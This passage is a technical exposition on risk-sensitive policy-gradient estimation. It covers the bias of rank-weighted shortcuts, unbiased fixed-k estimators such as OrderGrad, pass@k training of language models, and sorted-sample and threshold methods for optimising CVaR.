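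The argument is correct for episodes numbered in the order they were run. It fails for episodes numbered by rank, because an episode's rank depends on its return and so carries information about its score. The average of $\psi$ over episodes that return at most $x$ is $\nabla F(x)/F(x)$. If this average were always zero, the policy could not affect the return distribution.

A case with a known answer shows the size of the error. Let the return be normal with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, so that the score is $Z=R-\theta$, and let $g(s)=1-(1-s)^2$. Raising $\theta$ shifts every return equally, so the DRM is $\theta$ plus a constant and its derivative is exactly 1. The slope of $g$ at the survival probability of $R$ is $2\Phi(Z)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. In large batches the shortcut therefore tends to

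$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta+Z)\,2\Phi(Z)\,Z\big]=1+\frac{\theta}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

This limit is about 6.6 at $\theta=10$ and about −4.6 at $\theta=-10$, where the negative sign pushes the policy towards lower returns. For the cautious distortion $g(s)=s^2$, the limit is $1-\theta/\sqrt\pi$, which has the wrong sign whenever the mean return exceeds about 1.77 standard deviations, and increasing the batch size does not correct the error in either case.

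The shortcut's error comes entirely from the cross-episode products it drops. With this $g$, the DRM is the expected value of the higher of two independent returns. Its derivative is the mean of the higher return times the sum of both episodes' scores. The shortcut keeps only the higher return times its own episode's score, which averages $1+\theta/\sqrt\pi$. The dropped term is the higher return times the other episode's score, which averages $-\theta/\sqrt\pi$.

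The same error appears in the sure-2 example, where at $p=0.5$ the shortcut tends to $-1.375$ instead of $-0.75$. Holding the adversary's weights fixed and omitting the corrections in the dual approach also gave $-1.375$ earlier. The shortcut similarly treats the rank weights as constants, although ranks shift when the policy changes.

The error matters for the experiments of Pachal and colleagues, who used the shortcut throughout. The Gini deviation measures only spread, so its gradient should be zero when a parameter only shifts the returns. For normal returns with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the shortcut instead gives $\theta/(\sigma\sqrt\pi)$. On the humanoid task, their method reached a mean return of 103.0 with a standard deviation of 20.6 under the ordinary mean objective. At those values, the spurious gradient towards a higher mean would be about 2.8 times the ordinary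 policy gradient.

They found a mean of 124.8 when maximising the Gini deviation, and suggested that extra weight on high returns had sped up learning. The spurious term plausibly explains part of this, but it can't explain all of it. The mean also rose on the cliff-walk task, where returns are negative and the term should tend to lower the mean.

In the normal example, subtracting a baseline of $\theta$ from the return changes the shortcut's limit from $1+\theta/\sqrt\pi$ to the correct value of 1. Markowitz and colleagues argue that a constant baseline leaves the shortcut's expected value unchanged, but they treat the rank weight as a fixed factor. Subtracting a baseline only partly corrects the shortcut. If the return has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the DRM under $s^2$ is $-\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, and its derivative with respect to $\sigma$ is −0.56. At $\sigma=1$ the shortcut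 tends to −0.85 even though the mean is already zero, so it penalises spread about 1.5 times as strongly as it should.

Markowitz and colleagues' full algorithm subtracts a learned baseline that depends on the state. They compared it with PPO and TRPO, two standard policy gradient algorithms, in six simulated robot navigation tasks with obstacles, using 30 episodes per batch and five random seeds. One cautious setting gave both higher total reward and fewer costly incidents in five of the six tasks, and a milder setting did so in the sixth. They attribute this to better exploration and continued attention to the worst episodes. Both are good reasons to reweight episodes by rank, even if the formula is not the gradient of a DRM. For optimising a particular $g$, one of the two sorted estimators is the better choice.

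### Checking an implementation

These errors are hard to see in learning curves because a wrong gradient can still improve the return. A useful first check is to set $g(s)=s$, which should reproduce the ordinary policy gradient up to a baseline. This check does not detect the shortcut's error, which appears only when the slope of $g$ varies.

A more demanding check is a shift test, which adds the same constant to every return in a stored batch, leaves the scores unchanged and recomputes the estimate. The constant changes the value of a DRM or distortion riskmetric but not its gradient, so the two estimates should agree up to rounding error if the code subtracts the batch's average weight. Estimates from the plug-in formula should also agree if $M$ shifts with the returns. Without either adjustment, a correct estimator changes by a multiple of the mean score. This change averages to zero,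 so the comparison needs many batches. For a CPT value, the reference point must shift by the same constant as the returns.

The shortcut fails the shift test on normal returns. In the sure-2 example, it passes in large batches at every $p$ because the average of slope times score is zero there, but it still gives the wrong derivative. The shift test therefore has to be combined with a check on a problem that has an exact answer.

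The sure-2 problem with $g(s)=s^2$ is a good test case because its derivative with respect to $p$ is simply $-2+2.5p$. For a softmax policy with $p=\sigma(\theta)$, the derivative with respect to $\theta$ is this value times $p(1-p)$. It helps to test at more than one value of $p$. At $p=0.9$ the true derivative is $+0.25$ and the shortcut tends to $-0.875$, so the sign alone is enough to detect the mistake. A single batch of 100 episodes is too noisy to judge by, but the average over a few thousand batches separates the two clearly. Repeating the run with batches of 400 then distinguishes a coding error from finite-sample bias, which should shrink to about a quarter of its size.

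## Optimising the best, worst or middle of a fixed number of samples

The small-batch bias of the sorted estimators disappears if the objective itself refers to a fixed number of episodes. Draw $k$ independent episodes, sort their returns as $R_{(1:k)}\le\dots\le R_{(k:k)}$, and give the $j$-th smallest a fixed weight $c_j$. The objective is

$$J_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[T],\qquad T=\sum_{j=1}^k c_j R_{(j:k)}.$$

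Putting all the weight on the largest return gives the best of $k$, a natural objective for a language model that may try a problem several times. Putting it on the smallest gives the worst of $k$, and on the middle ranks a median or trimmed mean. OrderGrad, a method by Parmas and colleagues for these objectives, gives an unbiased gradient estimate for any $k$ and any weights.

### Polynomial distortions

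Write $s$ for the survival probability $1-F(x)$. The worst of $k$ returns exceeds $x$ only if all of them do, which has probability $s^k$. The best exceeds $x$ unless all of them fail to, which gives $1-(1-s)^k$. These two objectives are therefore DRMs with $g(s)=s^k$ and $g(s)=1-(1-s)^k$. The $j$-th smallest exceeds $x$ when at least $k-j+1$ of the returns do, so in general

$$g(s)=\sum_{j=1}^k c_j\sum_{i=k-j+1}^{k}\binom ki s^i(1-s)^{k-i}.$$

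The median of three, for example, has $g(s)=3s^2-2s^3$. It values the gamble on 5 or 0 at 2.5, the same as the mean does.

Nonnegative weights that sum to 1 give a DRM. Signed weights can give a measure of spread. For example, with two draws, a weight of $-\tfrac12$ on the lower return and $\tfrac12$ on the higher gives $s-s^2$, the distortion of the Gini deviation. Conversely, any polynomial $g$ of degree at most $k$ with $g(0)=0$ is the distortion for some set of weights on $k$ draws. The mean minus $\lambda$ times the Gini deviation needs only two draws, with weight $(1+\lambda)/2$ on the lower return and $(1-\lambda)/2$ on the higher.

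A larger $k$ reduces the effect of failed samples on the best-of-$k$ objective. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) illustrates this with a policy that draws $x$ from a normal distribution with a learned mean and a fixed standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is $x^2$ up to $x=1$ and zero beyond. As $k$ grows, the optimal mean moves towards 1, because a single draw just below 1 gives a high best-of-$k$ reward even if several others exceed 1.

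### An exactly unbiased gradient

The objective involves $k$ independent episodes, so its likelihood-ratio gradient contains the sum of their scores. The episodes are interchangeable, and each score contributes equally:

$$\nabla J_k=\mathbb{E}\big[T\,(\psi_1+\dots+\psi_k)\big]=k\,\mathbb{E}[T\,\psi_1].$$

An episode's weight is thus $k$ times the expected value of $T$ for a group that contains it. For the worst of $k$, the derivative of this weight with respect to the episode's return $v$ is $k\,(1-F(v))^{k-1} = g'(1-F(v))$, so the weight equals $\varphi$ in the general gradient formula, up to a constant.

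A batch of $m$ episodes contains many groups of $k$, and OrderGrad uses all of them:

1. For each episode $i$, compute $q_i$, the average of $T$ over all groups of size $k$ that contain $i$.
2. Compute $v_i$, the average of $T$ over all groups of size $k$ that do not contain $i$.
3. Estimate the gradient by $\frac km\sum_i (q_i-v_i)\,\psi_i$.

The other episodes are independent of episode $i$, so $q_i$ has the right mean given that episode, and $v_i$ is a valid baseline. The second step requires $m>k$.

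The worst of two samples is the DRM with $g(s)=s^2$. In the earlier unlucky batch of returns 0, 0, 2 and 5, the three pairs that contain the episode that returned 5 have minimums 0, 0 and 2, so $q=2/3$ for that episode. The three pairs without it all have minimum 0.

| Return | Score | $q_i$ | $v_i$ | Advantage $q_i-v_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
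| 2 | −2 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The estimate is $\frac24\big(-\frac43-\frac43-\frac43+\frac43\big)=-\frac43$, against a true derivative of $-0.75$. On the same batch, the two sorted formulas gave $+0.75$ and $-2.75$. Averaged over every possible batch of four, the OrderGrad estimate is exactly $-0.75$, but its standard deviation is 2.5, so an estimate from a single batch of this size is unreliable. With 100 episodes, the standard deviation is about 0.38, practically the same as for the biased estimator that subtracts the average weight.

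A little algebra shows that

$$q_i-v_i=\frac{m}{m-k}\,(q_i-\bar q),$$

where $\bar q$ is the batch average of the $q_i$. Subtracting the ordinary batch mean and rescaling therefore gives the same result as leaving each episode out of its own baseline. For $k=1$ this is the harmless factor that Han and Hu found for the mean return. The advantages add up to zero in every batch, so for weights that are the same at every update the estimate passes the shift test exactly.

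An implementation can sort the returns and use binomial coefficients to count how many groups have a given return at a given rank, without listing the groups. For example, the $r$-th smallest of $m$ returns is the minimum of $\binom{m-r}{k-1}$ groups. Sorting takes most of the computing time, and Parmas and colleagues measured about a millisecond for a batch of 10,000.

### Using a fixed k in place of CVaR

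No polynomial exactly matches the kinked distortion $g$ of CVaR at level $\alpha$. The obvious substitute is the mean of the lowest $\alpha k$ of $k$ returns. Its distortion at $s$ is the average of $g(\hat s)$, where $\hat s$ is the share of $k$ random episodes whose returns exceed the threshold. Because $g$ is convex, this average is never below $g(s)$, so the substitute's expected value is never below the CVaR it replaces.

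For the gamble on 5 or 0, CVaR of the worst half is 0. The substitute gives 1.25 with $k=2$, 0.94 with $k=4$, 0.62 with $k=10$ and 0.20 with $k=100$. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$ at the kink, but as $1/k$ for a distortion with bounded curvature.

A larger $k$ increases the variance of the gradient estimate. In one test, Parmas and colleagues drew $x$ from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, set the reward to $-x^2$, and compared OrderGrad with the exact gradient of the 20% CVaR. Raising $k$ reduced the bias but increased the variance. The bias arises because OrderGrad's fixed-$k$ objective differs from CVaR; OrderGrad is unbiased for its own objective at every $k$. Estimators of the exact CVaR gradient do not require choosing $k$, but they have to estimate a quantile.

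The simulated trading problem used $k=128$ and batches of 256 episodes. One asset had by far the highest return in normal periods but crashed in 10% of training episodes. The crash probability was 35% during testing. Ordinary REINFORCE put 70% of its capital into this asset, while the CVaR-trained policy put in 16% and moved mainly to a hedge. The CVaR-trained policy lost money in 0.5% of test runs, compared with 35% for REINFORCE, but its mean return was lower, at 10.7% compared with 14.6%.

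Optimising the middle ranks is useful when some rewards are wrong. Parmas and colleagues fitted a straight line to data in which 12% of the labels came from a different line. Training on the mean error gave a squared error of 1.1 on clean data, while training on the median or a trimmed mean gave about 0.065.

### How pass@k training developed

Most work on fixed-$k$ objectives concerns language models that solve problems with checkable answers. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, and max@k is the expected best reward among $k$ answers when rewards are not just 0 or 1. If $w$ is the probability of a correct answer to a given prompt, pass@k is $1-(1-w)^k$, and its gradient is

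$$k\,(1-w)^{k-1}\,\nabla w.$$

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives an estimator by differentiating this formula directly. The factor in front gives hard prompts more weight. With $k=10$, it is 9.1 for a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.02 for one that it solves half the time.

Koyamada and colleagues gave the first unbiased estimator of the gradient of the expected maximum. It multiplies the best reward by the sum of all $k$ scores. The estimate is very noisy because every answer in the group gets the same credit as the best one, a problem *RSPO* (2025) calls "hitchhiking". To reduce the noise, they used only a basic baseline computed from separate batches.

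Tang and colleagues (2025) used the highest reward among the other $k-1$ answers as each answer's baseline. Only the best answer then gets credit, equal to its lead over the second-best. Their method requires $k$ to equal the number of sampled answers. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group of 16 produces a learning signal only if exactly one answer is correct.

Walder and Karkhanis removed this restriction by averaging Tang and colleagues' weight over all groups of size $k$ within a larger batch. Each answer's weight is its average improvement on the best of $k-1$ others. The gradient estimate is unbiased, but the weight is never negative, so the update never directly lowers the probability of a wrong answer.

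*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with a further baseline. The usual baseline, the average weight of the other answers, would introduce bias because those weights are computed with answer $i$ as a competitor. The paper therefore recomputes them without answer $i$. The result equals $q_i-v_i$ for the top rank. The paper also shows that two methods from 2025, by Chen and colleagues for pass@k and by Bagirov and colleagues for max@k, give the same advantages up to scale. OrderGrad extends the formula from the top rank to every rank.

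The table compares these choices for groups of four answers with $k=2$. It gives the advantage of each correct and each wrong answer, without the common factor $k/m$.

| Correct answers | Mean reward | Pass@2, Walder and Karkhanis | Pass@2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1; −1/3 | 1; 0 | 1; −1/3 |
| 2 of 4 | 2/3; −2/3 | 2/3; 0 | 1/3; −1/3 |
| 3 of 4 | 1/3; −1 | 1/3; 0 | 0; 0 |

The centred signal is zero when fewer than $k$ answers are wrong, because every group of $k$ then contains a correct answer. *RSPO* treats further training on such prompts as redundant, since the model already solves them within $k$ tries. That is right if users get $k$ tries, but a user who gets only one would still benefit from further training.

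### What happened in language-model training

Walder and Karkhanis sampled 16 answers per problem and trained with different values of $k$. On a standard set of mathematics problems, increasing $k$ from 1 to 8 raised the pass@16 of Gemma 2 9B from 42.6% to 48.4% and lowered its pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. Tang and colleagues' method, with $k=16$, reached only 44.8% on pass@16, which is consistent with its sparse signal. Training with $k=8$ for the first 1,500 steps and $k=1$ afterwards improved pass@k for every $k$ above 1 without reducing pass@1.

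The gains were much larger on puzzles the model could rarely solve. On an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, ordinary training stalled at a pass@1 of 2%, while training with $k=8$ reached 27%. When correct answers are this rare, the extra weight on hard prompts can improve even single-try accuracy.

Takashiro and colleagues trained with $k=2$ and compared their centred advantages with Walder and Karkhanis's. Centring improved average pass@256 over five mathematics benchmarks by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For the Llama model, it also lowered a rough measure of gradient variance, taken from the optimiser's running averages, by 77% at the end of training.

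Parmas and colleagues used the same five benchmarks to test objectives that average the top two or three of $k$ answers, which should give a less noisy signal than using only the best. They sampled eight answers per training problem and compared these objectives with the best-of-$k$ objective and GRPO, a standard algorithm that subtracts the mean reward of a prompt's answers from each reward and divides by the rewards' standard deviation. All the methods used this division and PPO's clipping of large updates, so the proof of unbiasedness does not strictly cover them. The table gives percentages.

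| Objective | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 | pass@256 | Qwen3-4B-Base, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4 | 77.2 | 31.0 | 76.4 |
| Mean (GRPO) | 42.3 | 77.6 | 41.1 | 71.9 |
| Best of 2 | 41.9 | 77.9 | 40.3 | 78.1 |
| Best of 4 | 38.8 | 80.2 | 35.9 | 78.5 |
| Best of 6 | 33.1 | 79.3 | 31.9 | 76.8 |
| Top 2 of 4 | 40.6 | 79.8 | 41.5 | 81.0 |
| Top 2 of 6 | 39.9 | 80.2 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
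| Top 3 of 6 | 39.3 | 79.0 | 37.8 | 80.2 |

The clearest result is for Qwen3-4B-Base, where GRPO improved pass@1 but lowered pass@256 below the untrained model's. Optimising the top 2 of 4 samples matched GRPO on pass@1 and beat it by 9 points on pass@256. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same objective gained only 2 points on pass@256, no better than optimising the best of 4, and lost almost 2 on pass@1. Raising $k$ from 4 to 6 while still optimising the top two reduced pass@1 in both models and barely changed pass@256.

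Small differences in this table mean little. Parmas and colleagues list the best-of-2 objective twice, as a baseline and as a case of OrderGrad, and the two results differ by up to 1.4 points even though the advantages are mathematically the same.

Another experiment penalised long answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the GRPO version, every answer's reward was its correctness minus 0.2 times its length as a share of the maximum. Answers collapsed to degenerate short outputs, and pass@1 fell from 42.3% to 15.7%. OrderGrad instead rewarded correctness in the top two of four answers and penalised length only in the longest two, with weight 0.4. Extremely long answers disappeared, while pass@1 stayed at 40.3% and pass@256 fell by 2 points to 77.8%. Penalising only the longest answers is a sensible way to use rank weights, but the comparison includes just one GRPO penalty, and a smaller one might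 have avoided the collapse.

### Should language-model training be risk-seeking or risk-averse?

Two papers from September and October 2025 recommend opposite attitudes to risk for the same purpose, which is to keep the model exploring. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use a risk-seeking objective, the exponential utility $\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$ with $\beta>0$. As $\beta$ grows, it moves smoothly from the mean reward to the maximum. Their algorithm, RS-GRPO, replaces the usual advantage with

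$$\frac1\beta\left(\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\text{group average of }e^{\beta R}}-1\right).$$

This estimator divides by an estimated average, so it is biased in small groups, unlike the fixed-$k$ estimators. But its signal doesn't vanish on easy prompts. With $\beta=2$ and three of four answers correct, each correct answer gets 0.14 and the wrong one gets −0.41, whereas the centred pass@2 estimator gives all four zero.

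They illustrate the benefit with 100 possible actions, each with a fixed reward. The policy starts concentrated around an action worth 0.6, some distance from the best one, worth 1. It stayed at 0.6 under ordinary training but reached 1 with $\beta\ge4$. They also prove that increasing $\beta$ beyond some point makes the first step towards the best action smaller.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one large problem set, RS-GRPO raised average pass@1 from GRPO's 26.6% to 28.6% and pass@32 from 45.3% to 48.3%. Two pass@k methods scored higher on pass@32, at 49.8% and 51.0%, but slightly lower than GRPO on pass@1. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, RS-GRPO did not beat the untrained model at high $k$.

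Jiang and colleagues also tested Walder and Karkhanis's estimator on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with much worse results than in the original paper. It scored below GRPO on pass@1 (16.7% against 21.4%) and pass@32 (36.6% against 37.5%). They attribute this to the lack of negative advantages, which made the model's answers lose variety quickly. Takashiro and colleagues' gains from centring are consistent with this explanation.

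Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, instead recommend risk aversion. Their objective gives extra weight to the worst 20% of scores, normal weight to the next 60% and none to the best 20%. A single answer is only right or wrong, so they add up the scores of five different questions to get a distribution with more than two values. They track its quantiles from one update to the next. They report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached an average pass@1 of 46.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 40.4% with GRPO and 43.9% with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. A risk-seeking version of their objective improved faster for the first 50 steps but then levelled off, reaching 54% on another mathematics test, against 56% for the risk-averse version.

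The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the papers apply risk to different distributions. Jiang and colleagues apply it to the answers to one prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards, any DRM of those answers is $g(w)$, and its gradient is $g'(w)\nabla w$. A risk-seeking, concave $g$ is steepest at small $w$, so it favours hard prompts, while a risk-averse, convex $g$ favours easy ones. Ren and colleagues pool scores across questions, and the lowest scores come largely from hard questions. Both methods therefore direct training towards problems that the model usually fails.

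The *RiskPO* experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from risk aversion. The advantage, as printed, is negative below the upper quantile and zero above it, so the update discourages poor answers but never directly encourages good ones. Jiang and colleagues argue that advantages that are never negative reduce variety. If so, advantages that are never positive may help to preserve it, whatever the attitude to risk. Combining questions also matters, since the average on two easier benchmarks fell from 68.3% to 65.8% without it.

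Image and molecule generators are often fine-tuned with a penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, De Santi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward quantile of the optimal fine-tuned model can be computed in advance from the original model's samples. One ordinary fine-tuning run with a modified reward is then enough. For the best tail, the new reward is the amount by which a sample's original reward exceeds this quantile, divided by the size of the tail. For the worst tail, it is minus the shortfall below the quantile, also divided by the size of the tail. Fixing the weights in advance usually gives the wrong gradient, but here they are already the correct weights for the final model.

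## Optimising conditional value at risk

The mean of the lowest returns in a fixed-size group only approximates CVaR, but CVaR has an exact gradient, which we can estimate by sorting a single batch of episodes by return. This estimator is difficult to use in practice because it gives zero weight to most episodes, and in some problems to all of them.

### The gradient of the lower tail

Write $q$ for the VaR at level $\alpha$. CVaR's distortion has slope $1/\alpha$ at thresholds below $q$ and slope 0 above it. The general weight $\varphi(v)$ therefore grows at rate $1/\alpha$ until $v$ reaches $q$ and then stays constant. If we choose the baseline so that this constant is zero, we get

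$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}=\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R-q)\,\mathbf 1\{R\le q\}\,\psi\big].$$

When the return has a continuous distribution, exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have returns at or below the VaR, $q$. The gradient is then the average over these episodes of the score weighted by the return minus $q$. These weights are never positive, so the update only discourages bad episodes, and it discourages the worst ones most.

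Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the formula directly, by differentiating

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\frac1\alpha\int_{-\infty}^{q}x f(x)\,dx,$$

where $f$ is the density of the return. The parameters affect both $f$ and the upper limit $q$, and the moving limit contributes $\frac1\alpha\,q f(q)\nabla q$. Since the tail must always contain a share $\alpha$ of episodes, $f(q)\nabla q=-\int_{-\infty}^q\nabla f(x)\,dx$. Substituting this replaces $x$ by $x-q$ inside the integral. The VaR term thus accounts for episodes that enter or leave the tail when the policy changes.

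Applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst episodes without subtracting $q$ gives an inconsistent estimator, meaning that its error remains however large the batch is. Subtracting a constant leaves the expected estimate unchanged only when the scores average zero, and the scores of the worst episodes average $\nabla F(q)/\alpha$ instead.

Tamar and colleagues illustrate this with $\alpha=1/2$ and a normal return of mean $\theta$ and variance 1, for which the true derivative is again 1. Without the VaR term, the estimate tends to

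$$1-\theta\sqrt{2/\pi},$$

which has the wrong sign once $\theta$ exceeds about 1.25. (Their supplement prints a plus sign, but the average score in the lower half is negative.) At $\theta=10$ the limit is about −7. The returns are then nearly all positive, so the shortcut reinforces the very episodes that did worst. Markowitz and colleagues' rank-weighted formula, without a baseline, reduces to this estimator when the distortion is CVaR's.

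### The sorted-sample estimator

Tamar and colleagues' algorithm, GCVaR, has three steps:

1. Run $m$ episodes and sort the returns.
2. Take $\hat q=R_{(k)}$ with $k=\lceil\alpha m\rceil$ as the estimate of VaR.
3. Estimate the gradient by
$$\frac1{\alpha m}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_{(i)}-\hat q\big)\,\psi_{(i)}.$$

For the earlier returns −8, 3, 4, 5 and 6 with $\alpha=0.4$, $\hat q$ is 3. The episode that returned −8 gets a weight of $-11/(0.4\cdot5)=-5.5$, and the others get zero. Rearranging the sum shows that GCVaR equals Vijayan and Prashanth's plug-in formula with CVaR's distortion, if we set the slope at the kink to 0. The upper bound $M$ drops out because the slope is also 0 at the top of the distribution.

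The episode that defines $\hat q$ always has weight zero, so at most $k-1$ episodes contribute to the gradient estimate. At $\alpha=0.05$, a batch of 100 uses at most four episodes, and a batch of 20 always gives an estimate of zero.

Since $\hat q$ comes from the same small sample, the estimate is biased. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias is at most of order $m^{-1/2}$. Their proof bounds it by the average absolute error of the sample quantile, which ignores the fact that errors in the two directions partly cancel. In the simple case where $\theta$ shifts all returns equally, a direct calculation gives an average estimate of

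$$1-\frac1{\alpha m}$$

when $\alpha m$ is a whole number. The bias here shrinks as $1/m$, but the number that matters is $\alpha m$. At $\alpha=0.05$, the estimate is 20% too small on average with 100 episodes and 2% too small with 1,000.

The bias theorem requires a bounded return with a continuous distribution, bounded scores, and finite gradients for VaR and CVaR. The density must be positive and continuous at $q$, since otherwise a small error in probability could produce a large error in the quantile. The theorem also requires technical conditions on the shape of the set of tail outcomes.

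Under these conditions, and if CVaR has a continuous gradient, repeated updates converge to the stable stationary points of exact gradient ascent. The step sizes must shrink and the batches must grow so that the accumulated bias stays finite. For update $i$, a step size of $1/i$ and a batch of $(\log i)^4$ episodes are enough, or about 2,300 episodes at the thousandth update.

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, with scores of 1, 4, 8 and 16 for clearing one to four lines at once. Clearing several lines together scores more but requires the player to leave deep gaps, which raise the stack. With $\alpha=0.05$ and 1,000 games per update, the CVaR policy learned to avoid such gaps, which gave it a somewhat lower average score but a better lower tail.

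Another experiment used $\alpha=0.01$ with 200 games per update, a setting in which each plain GCVaR update relies on only one game. Importance sampling from a modified simulator that produced bad games more often made learning more than twice as fast. Correcting for this modification requires knowing how it changed the simulator's transition probabilities.

### Optimising the threshold with the policy

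Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is itself the solution of a maximisation problem. For returns it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{k}\;\Big\{k-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(k-R)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The maximum occurs at $k=q$. For the five returns at $\alpha=0.4$, the expression equals −2.5 at $k=3$, which is the mean of −8 and 3. It is still −2.5 at $k=4$ and falls to −3 at $k=5$.

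This form avoids sorting. For a fixed $k$, the problem is to maximise an ordinary expectation, with the shortfall $(k-R)^+$ as a penalty. We can therefore improve $k$ and the policy together, using one episode at a time:

$$k\leftarrow k+\zeta\Big(1-\frac{\mathbf 1\{R\le k\}}{\alpha}\Big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{\alpha}\,(k-R)^+\,\psi.$$

At $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold $k$ rises by $\zeta$ after an episode whose return is above it and falls by $19\zeta$ after any other episode. These moves balance when one episode in twenty has a return at or below the threshold. Every value of $k$ gives a lower bound on CVaR, so the policy update follows the gradient of a lower bound even if $k$ is wrong.

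The usual convergence proofs require $\eta$ to shrink faster than $\zeta$. The policy then changes slowly enough relative to the threshold $k$ that $k$ stays close to the current VaR.

Prashanth (2014), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, uses this idea for problems that limit risk instead of optimising it. In terms of returns, the task is to maximise the expected return subject to $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y)\ge b$, where $Y$ is the total of a second reward. A multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ turns the constraint into a price, so that the policy maximises

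$$\mathbb{E}[R]+\lambda\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y)-b\big),$$

and $\lambda$ rises whenever the estimated CVaR is below $b$. Four quantities change at once. The threshold has the largest steps, followed by a running estimate of CVaR, then the policy, then $\lambda$. A second version estimates VaR, CVaR and the gradients from a batch, which leaves only two speeds. Prashanth proves that both versions converge in the limit to a locally optimal policy.

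The first algorithm, as printed, multiplies each score by a running average of past costs. That average barely depends on the current episode, so the product gives almost no information about the gradient. Implementations should instead use the episode's own cost, as the gradient formulas in the same paper do.

Chow and colleagues (2018) also treat CVaR as a constraint. In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) note that their threshold-based update closely resembles the sorted update.

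Tamar and colleagues argue that their method is simpler and faster because it uses a single step-size schedule, whereas a method with several schedules is only as fast as the slowest one. However, their batch size must keep growing. Threshold tracking makes sense when episodes arrive one at a time or when the problem has a constraint, which requires a slowly changing multiplier anyway.

### What the kink breaks and what smoothing restores

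Convergence proofs for smooth distortions assume that $g$ has bounded curvature, so that a small change in the policy changes the gradient only slightly. CVaR's $g$ has a kink, and no finite bound exists. When the return has a density, the second derivative of CVaR with respect to a single parameter contains the term

$$\frac{1}{\alpha f(q)}\left(\frac{\partial F(q)}{\partial\theta}\right)^2.$$

If few episodes return values near $q$, then $f(q)$ is small and the gradient can change very quickly.

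The term is never negative, because CVaR is the maximum over $k$ of functions that are smooth in $\theta$, so it can have V-shaped kinks but no sharp peaks. If we hold $k$ at the current VaR and take a small enough step along the exact gradient, the smooth function for that $k$ rises, and the new CVaR is at least as high as that function. Exact gradient ascent therefore still increases CVaR at a kink. The proofs that fail are those that need gradients at neighbouring policies to be similar, or that bound the estimation error through the curvature of $g$.

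Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, smooth the penalty itself. In terms of returns, their objective is

$$\max_k\;\Big\{k-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1\alpha\log\big(1-\alpha+\alpha e^{(k-R)/\lambda}\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The weight on the shortfall now rises gradually from 0 for returns far above $k$ to $1/\alpha$ for returns far below it. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the solution approaches the CVaR solution, but the maximum curvature of the penalty, $1/(4\alpha\lambda)$, grows. Stochastic gradient descent then needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ gradient computations to reach a gradient of length $\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-6}$ for an earlier smoothing by Soma and Yoshida. The bound on the number of computations also grows as $\alpha^{-3}$, so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% multiplies it by a thousand.

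Jin and colleagues prove this for training on a fixed data distribution, where the parameters change the loss on each example. In policy gradient methods, the parameters change the probabilities of episodes, so the theorem does not directly apply. Their experiments suggest that smoothing helps. On two image tasks with $\alpha=0.02$, training on plain CVaR was erratic, while training on the smoothed version reached a clearly lower CVaR of the loss.

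Many problems have atoms, which are individual returns with positive probability. CVaR can still be smooth when there is an atom at $q$, because a small change in the policy usually leaves $q$ where it is. But the atom makes it important to divide the sum of weighted scores by $\alpha m$, not by the number of episodes that return at most $q$. In the sure-2 example, take $\alpha=0.25$ and a policy that gambles with probability $p=0.2$. Then $q=2$, and 90% of episodes return at most 2. Dividing by the number of these episodes gives a derivative of about −1.1, while the true value is −4. For the same reason, the common definition of CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below VaR gives 1.78 here, although the worst quarter averages 1.2.

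### When the gradient vanishes

A more serious problem in the same example is that a policy starting above $p=0.5$ gets no signal, even though never gambling would raise its CVaR from 0 to 2. CVaR of the worst quarter is $2-4p$ up to $p=0.5$, so training that starts below that point moves steadily towards the sure 2. Beyond $p=0.5$, CVaR is 0 because the worst quarter contains only zeros. Every episode in the tail then returns exactly $q$, so every weight is zero.

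Sampling error can still produce a useful update, since a batch may by chance contain too few zeros to fill its worst quarter. At $p=0.6$ this happens in about 11% of batches of 100 episodes, and the update then correctly discourages gambling. With 400 episodes it happens in about 1% of batches, so a larger batch makes the problem worse. At $p=0.9$, only about one in 90,000 batches of 100 episodes gives any signal.

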